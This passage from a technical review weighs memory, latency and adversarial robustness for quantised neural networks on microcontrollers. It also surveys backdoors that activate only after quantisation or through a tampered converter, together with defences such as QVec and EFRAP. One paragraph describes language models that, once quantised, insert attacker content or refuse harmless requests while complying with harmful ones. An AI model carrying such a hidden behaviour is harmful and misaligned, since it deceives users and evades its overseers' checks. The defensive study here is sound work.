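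Adding random noise to the float32 weights is simpler. Ma and colleagues recommend it because a small amount disrupted their backdoor with little loss of accuracy. But a larger amount brought the backdoor back by undoing the changes that had hidden it in float32. When Hong and colleagues added noise, their trigger still succeeded on 97.8% of images at 8 bits.

Yang and colleagues offer a more systematic alternative, QVec, which moves each weight away from the grid point it would round to:

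W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

W is the original weight, Q(W) its rounded value and α the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 0.5 and a weight is 10.6 steps. It would normally round to 11, but the correction moves it to 10.4, which rounds to 10. A weight of 10.8 moves only to 10.7 and still rounds to 11. QVec therefore changes the rounding of weights far from their grid points, much as EFRAP does, but without optimising each layer.

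The table gives the trigger's success rate for two backdoors on three 8-bit networks. The QVec results use its stricter accuracy limit. LAC, a defence from *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), brings the quantised network's activations closer to the original's.

| Network and data | None | Noise | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
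|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 98.0%, 99.7% | 28.0%, 4.9% | 0.3%, 6.8% | 0.5%, 7.3% | 0.1%, 1.5% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 97.3%, 96.7% | 5.8%, 34.6% | 0.5%, 1.3% | 0.5%, 1.3% | 0.2%, 5.2% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 98.0%, 97.5% | 6.5%, 54.7% | 4.2%, 1.8% | 3.6%, 1.5% | 0.2%, 1.5% |

Noise was again erratic, but the other three defences worked well here. QVec was weaker at four bits, where the trigger still worked on 14% to 18% of images for the CIFAR-10 MobileNetV2.

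The QVec results may be too favourable. The procedure picks the α with the lowest trigger success rate among those that keep accuracy high enough, but a real defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate. Neither of the two backdoors tested was Ma and colleagues', which was built for TensorFlow Lite, so the tests don't show whether QVec would stop it.

Yang and colleagues state that QVec is not meant for ordinary backdoors, and *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of defences built for quantisation backdoors. A developer using a network from an unknown source should therefore test for ordinary backdoors too.

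Quantisation can activate harmful behaviour in language models. *ReQOR* (2026) considers models that, only after quantisation, insert an attacker's content, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. This behaviour needs no separate trigger, so comparing the original and quantised versions on suitable prompts could reveal it.

### Tampered converters and records of origin

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, showed that a tampered quantisation tool could add a backdoor to a clean network by changing only which way the weights round. EFRAP also controls the rounding direction, but as a defence.

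At 8 bits, the trigger worked on 35.10% of CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18, 61.31% for a VGG-16 and 99.22% for a small vision transformer. The ResNet-18 lost about three points of ordinary accuracy, which might alert a careful developer, but the transformer lost only 0.3 points. At 4 bits, where rounding moves the weights further, all three success rates were above 87%.

A developer with the float32 network can check for this kind of tampering. If a converter rounds to the nearest value, every stored integer should be within half a step of its float32 weight, after allowing for merged layers. The check would reveal weights rounded the wrong way, although EFRAP and some legitimate quantisation methods also produce them. It can't detect Ma and colleagues' backdoor, because the converter rounds those weights correctly.

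It helps to record who supplied the float32 network, which converter version and settings produced the .tflite file, and which calibration set the developer used. Cryptographic hashes of the files make later changes detectable. These records can't show that the supplier was honest, but they let a developer repeat the conversion with a trusted copy of the converter and find every product that contains a suspect model.

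The researchers demonstrated these attacks in the laboratory, on models they had prepared themselves. To show that their scenario is plausible, Chen and colleagues cite real incidents, including a campaign of malicious Python packages that affected more than 170,000 users and an intern's alleged sabotage of AI training at ByteDance in 2024. Those incidents involved tampering with software, not backdoors activated by quantisation.

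## Weighing size, latency and robustness

When several converted versions of a network pass their tests, the developer has to choose between them based on memory, speed, ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack. Few studies measure all four on the same model.

### An intrusion detector for a Cortex-M4

In *Quantized Intrusion Detection for Resource-Constrained IoT*, Ullah, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise attacks in network traffic, converted it with TensorFlow Lite, and used an Arm Cortex-M4 as the reference chip. The int8 model takes 25.72 KB instead of 58.02 KB, and its latency is 0.083 ms instead of 0.995 ms. Its accuracy is 99.10% on ordinary data and 97.50% under PGD with a budget of 0.3.

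The file shrank by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4. If the parts that quantisation doesn't shrink take the same space in both files, the network has about 10,800 weights and 15 KB of other data. In such a small model, the list of operations and the scales can take more space than the weights.

The latency and energy figures are estimates, and the int8 latency of 0.083 ms looks optimistic. On a 120 MHz Cortex-M4, Plumerai measured 8.5 ms for TFLite Micro's anomaly detector, which needs 0.26 million multiplications. At that rate, 10,800 multiplications, one per weight, would take 0.35 ms, and a convolution uses each weight more than once. The int8 energy figure of 0.0083 mJ is exactly the latency multiplied by 100 milliwatts, so any error in the latency also affects the energy figure.

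The abstract gives accuracy under attack only for the int8 model, which isn't enough to tell whether quantisation helped, hurt or made no difference to robustness. PGD needs gradients, which a .tflite file doesn't provide, so they must have come from another version of the model. If that was the float32 network, its accuracy under the same attack would show whether PGD worked at all.

The budget also makes the small loss of 1.6 points suspicious. If the traffic features run from 0 to 1, PGD could move each of them by 30% of its range. A network without adversarial training would be unlikely to withstand that, so the attack may have failed. Real intruders, however, have less freedom than PGD. They can pad or delay packets, but only in ways that still let the intrusion work.

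### Forecasts from quantised networks

Arora's master's project at San José State University, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Common Adversaries* (2025), tested LSTMs that predict a number instead of a class. An LSTM reads a series of measurements step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Arora trained one on weather data from Jena, Germany, and made float16, int8 and 4-bit versions of it. The 4-bit method chooses where to clip values, then corrects the average error that clipping and rounding cause.

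All the quantised versions lost a little accuracy on ordinary data, and the 4-bit ones resisted FGSM and BIM better. Arora found similar patterns in data on Beijing air pollution and household energy use. In *Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Permeability*, Siddiqui also reports a preliminary result that quantised transformer forecasters were more robust than the full-precision version.

These results don't yet show that quantisation protects a forecaster. FGSM and BIM use gradients, so coarse rounding can weaken these attacks, as it does with classifiers. A 4-bit forecaster that responds less to its input would also look robust, because attacks would change its predictions less. In the extreme case, a model that always predicted 10 °C would forecast badly, but no attack could make it worse. A fair comparison would therefore use the total error under attack rather than the increase the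 attack caused.

Arora also tried four defences that need no retraining: clipping the input, taking a running median, smoothing, and reducing the number of input levels. They restored much of the lost performance but, like the image filters, still need testing against an attacker who knows about them. A running median also uses memory on the device to store recent measurements, and it delays the response to a sudden real change.

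### Pruned and clustered networks

Pruning can seem to have almost no drawbacks if one ignores robustness. The survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a MobileNetV2 that became 1.9 times smaller after half its weights were removed, with a loss of less than 1% in ImageNet accuracy.

Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik (2025), in *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, tested quantisation, pruning and weight clustering, separately and together. They used FGSM and PGD to alter both the training and the test data. Reducing the model's size generally lowered its robustness, but combining methods did no more harm than using one alone. Some methods may even have improved robustness to small perturbations.

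The abstract doesn't give the size of the losses, so a developer can't weigh them against the memory saved. The networks also trained on the same kinds of attack used to test them, which may have made them look more robust than they would be against a different attack. There is especially little evidence on clustering. In principle, clustering the weights into 16 shared values is like rounding them to an uneven 4-bit grid. It doesn't quantise the activations, so it should mainly shift the class boundaries, as weight rounding does.

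In *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) pruned four kinds of CIFAR-10 network, keeping between a half and a thirty-second of the weights, and then quantised them to 8 bits. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. For the quantised networks, they used gradients from the full-precision versions.

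No pruning method gave enough accuracy under attack to serve as a defence, and heavier pruning had no consistent effect. Quantisation made a negligible difference at every level of pruning, though it usually raised accuracy slightly under attack. This is consistent with the Oak Ridge finding that combining methods does no extra harm. The gain may have arisen because the attack fitted the full-precision network slightly better than the quantised one. This is more likely than O'Brien Weiss and colleagues' suggestion that rounding muted the perturbations, because a change of 8/255 is eight steps on an int8 input grid, which is too large for rounding to remove.

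Their own method, greedy adversarial pruning, removes the weights with the largest positive gradient g when the network processes adversarial examples. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w·g. Because g is positive, this lowers the loss only if w is also positive, but the method ignores the sign of w. Some of its effect may come from the 40 epochs of fine-tuning that followed.

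When applied across the whole network, this method made the pruned networks resist adversarial examples from the unpruned original, with accuracy never far below their ordinary accuracy. But PGD still succeeded against them when it used their own gradients, so testing only with the original network's examples would have made the pruning look like a defence.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer between a network and its compressed version. They pruned and quantised a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 network, then retrained them for 300 epochs or more. The examples usually transferred in both directions, except at extreme levels of pruning. Above 8 bits, the number of bits made almost no difference.

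At 4 bits, the networks resisted attacks somewhat better. Zhao and colleagues credit this mainly to clipping, which stops an attacker from driving one activation far above the others. Their 4-bit format had fewer bits for both the integer and fractional parts of each number, so the experiment changed the range and the step size together. LiteRT fits its ranges to calibration data, so the result may not apply to its models.

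Zhao and colleagues also point out a risk to the manufacturer. Someone who buys a cheap device and learns to fool its compressed model may be able to fool the original network and other products derived from it, including more expensive ones.

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe pruning methods that score each weight by its effect on robustness or include robustness in the optimisation, and they maintain a public benchmark. However, removing individual weights, as O'Brien Weiss and colleagues did, saves no flash on a microcontroller if the model is stored in an ordinary int8 file.

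### A larger int8 network or a smaller float32 one

The same amount of flash can hold either a float32 network or an int8 network with four times as many weights. Doubling the channels in every convolution gives roughly four times the weights and multiplications but only twice the activations. The table applies this to MLPerf Tiny's image classifier, which has about 78,000 weights.

| | Original, float32 | Twice the channels, int8 |
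|---|---|---|
| Weights in flash | 312 KB | 312 KB |
| Activations in SRAM | 192 KB | 96 KB |
| Multiplications | 12.5 million | about 50 million |

The int8 network needs half the SRAM. It may be slower, because it does four times as many multiplications, and Google's documented int8 speed-up of three times or more might not make up for that. On a chip without floating-point hardware, int8 gives a larger speed-up.

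No published study seems to settle which network would do better under attack. Indirect evidence favours the larger int8 network if it has been adversarially trained. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues cite findings that larger networks are more robust than smaller ones, and Li and colleagues measured no loss of robustness when they quantised an adversarially trained ResNet-20 to 8 bits after training. Without adversarial training, a strong attack would probably fool both networks on nearly every image.

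A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so in int8 it is slightly smaller than the float32 image classifier in the table, but existing results don't show which of the two is more robust. After adversarial training, the int8 ResNet-20 had 46.6% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and Costa and Pinto's float32 version of the table's classifier had 69.3% under AutoAttack with a much smaller budget of about 1/255.

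Ayaz and colleagues give flash sizes for one network in eight formats, down to 140 KB with binary weights. Every version has the same architecture, so these sizes don't answer the question either. Their float32 version also scored only 52.7% on CIFAR-10, 28 points below the ternary one. Coarser weights are unlikely to add that much accuracy, so the float32 training probably went badly.

A proper test would involve training both networks adversarially with the same data and settings, repeating this from several random starting points, and attacking each trained model with the same perturbation limits.

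### A decision table for one classifier

A useful comparison table has a row for each configuration and a column for each requirement. Attacks need two columns, one for transfer attacks and one for adaptive attacks, which are designed around everything in the model under test, including its rounding and defences.

This table covers MLPerf Tiny's image classifier on CIFAR-10. A question mark means that the figure is missing.

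| Configuration | Flash | SRAM | Latency | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 312 KB | 192 KB | ? | 88.3% | ? | not needed | 7.1% |
| float32, PGD training | 312 KB | 192 KB | ? | 82.2% | ? | not needed | 69.3% |
| int16 | ? | 96 KB | ? | 88.2% | ? | 8.0% | ? |
| int8 | 96 KB | 48 KB | 376 ms | 87.5% | ? | 9.8% | ? |
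| int8, PGD training | 96 KB | 48 KB | 376 ms | 81.8% | ? | 73.2% | ? |
| int8, Sinkhorn training | 96 KB | 48 KB | 376 ms | 81.3% | ? | 72.3% | ? |

All the accuracies come from Costa and Pinto, and both attack columns use AutoAttack with a budget of about 1/255. For the float32 models, AutoAttack used the model's own gradients, so it counts as adaptive here. The int8 file size and latency come from Plumerai and are for the benchmark's own copy of the network on a 120 MHz Cortex-M4. The SRAM figures include only activations, and the float32 flash figures include only weights.

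An adaptive attacker can reuse the transferred examples, so a model's adaptive score can't be higher than its transfer score. The undefended int8 model would therefore score at most 9.8% under an adaptive attack, and measuring the exact figure would add little. The PGD-trained int8 model could score anywhere from 0% to 73.2%, so an attack through a copy with simulated rounding would be most useful there.

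The column for shifted inputs is empty. Hu and colleagues tested an int8 ResNet-20 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but their network was larger and trained separately, so its score can't be used here. Filling the column requires only a set of corrupted images and one inference per image for each model.

### Figures that cannot share a column

Huckelberry and colleagues' result of 38.0% for the int8 classifier at 8/255 can't fill the gap in the adaptive column because it came from a weaker attack on a separately trained copy of the network. Next to 9.8% at 1/255, it would also suggest that the model is more robust at the larger perturbation budget, which is impossible for a single model.

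Perturbation budgets can differ even when their numerical values match. Ullah and colleagues apply a budget of 0.3 to traffic features, while Galloway and colleagues apply the same value to pixels in handwritten digits. Readers can compare budgets only if they know the norm and scale of each.

"Size" also has several meanings. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey, uses it to mean the flash memory that the parameters occupy. In the intrusion detector, the parameters would take up about 11 KB of the 25.72 KB file. The finished program is larger than the file because it also contains the runtime.

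Latency depends on the software as well as the chip. Huckelberry and colleagues' query times work out at about 245 ms per image on a NUCLEO-F401RE, 130 ms on a NUCLEO-G474RE and 36 ms on a NUCLEO-H743ZI2. The last figure is close to the 33 ms between frames from the board's camera, so the model itself may be faster. The F401RE's Cortex-M4 has a lower clock speed than Plumerai's but took only about two-thirds as long, most likely because the inference software was different.

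Small differences within a column may also be due to chance. Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack scores are all multiples of 0.1%, which suggests they tested on 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, a score of 73.2% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the table doesn't show whether PGD or Sinkhorn training is better.

When two models classify the same images, McNemar's test gives a sharper comparison. Ullah and colleagues used it for their intrusion detectors. It counts the inputs that only the first model gets right (b) and those that only the second gets right (c), and computes

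χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If two models were equally accurate, χ² would exceed 3.84 by chance less than 5% of the time. Hu and colleagues' int8 ResNet-20 was right on four more images than the original, and the two models disagreed on 456. If one model was right in every disagreement, the original alone was right on 226 images (b) and the int8 model alone on 230 (c). χ² is then 0.035, so the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant.

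### Which limit to fix first

Memory should come first, because a model that doesn't fit can't run, and the developer can check this before training. SRAM is usually the harder limit, since the amount needed depends on the layer sizes, and pruning individual weights doesn't reduce it.

Latency comes next, measured on the board with the runtime that will ship. A battery-powered device also needs an energy limit. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* gives 64 KB of RAM, 10 ms and 1 mJ per inference as example limits. The int8 image classifier's activations would fit in 64 KB, leaving 16 KB for everything else, but the classifier's 376 ms latency would be almost 38 times the limit. The developer would need a different network or a faster chip before robustness mattered.

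In *Intrusion Detection on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices with Hardware-Aware ML and DL*, Diab, Chehade and colleagues (2025) searched for the most accurate intrusion detectors within fixed limits on flash, RAM and computation. They considered both decision trees and small convolutional networks. One set of trees reached 95.3% accuracy with 75 KB of flash, so the best model within the limits need not be a neural network.

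The developer should also set the attack budget before testing, based on what an attacker could realistically do to the input. A developer who sets it afterwards may be tempted to choose one that makes their preferred model look good.

Suppose the board has 128 KB of SRAM and must classify an image within half a second. The float32 models don't fit because their activations need 192 KB. The int16 model leaves 32 KB for the rest of the program, but its latency has not been measured, so the int8 models are the remaining candidates.

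### When adversarial training is worth its cost

PGD training costs the int8 classifier 5.7 points of ordinary accuracy and adds 63.4 points under the transfer attack. If a is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, the average accuracy is

(1 − a) × ordinary accuracy + a × adversarial accuracy

The two int8 models have the same average when a is about 8%. Below that, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall. By the same calculation, the break-even point is about 14% for Costa and Pinto's person detector and 1.4% for their coffee-plant classifier, which lost only one percentage point of ordinary accuracy.

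Most devices will never have 8% of their inputs attacked, but some mistakes do more harm than others. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even point for the image classifier falls to about 0.09%, or one input in 1,100. Assuming that much harm might be sensible for a door lock but probably isn't for a toy.

These break-even points depend on 73.2% being the defended model's true accuracy under attack. If an adaptive attack cut that accuracy to 40%, PGD training would gain about 30 points instead of 63, and the break-even point would rise from 8% to about 16%. A larger attack budget could also change the break-even point, so the developer should repeat the calculation at every budget that matters for the product.
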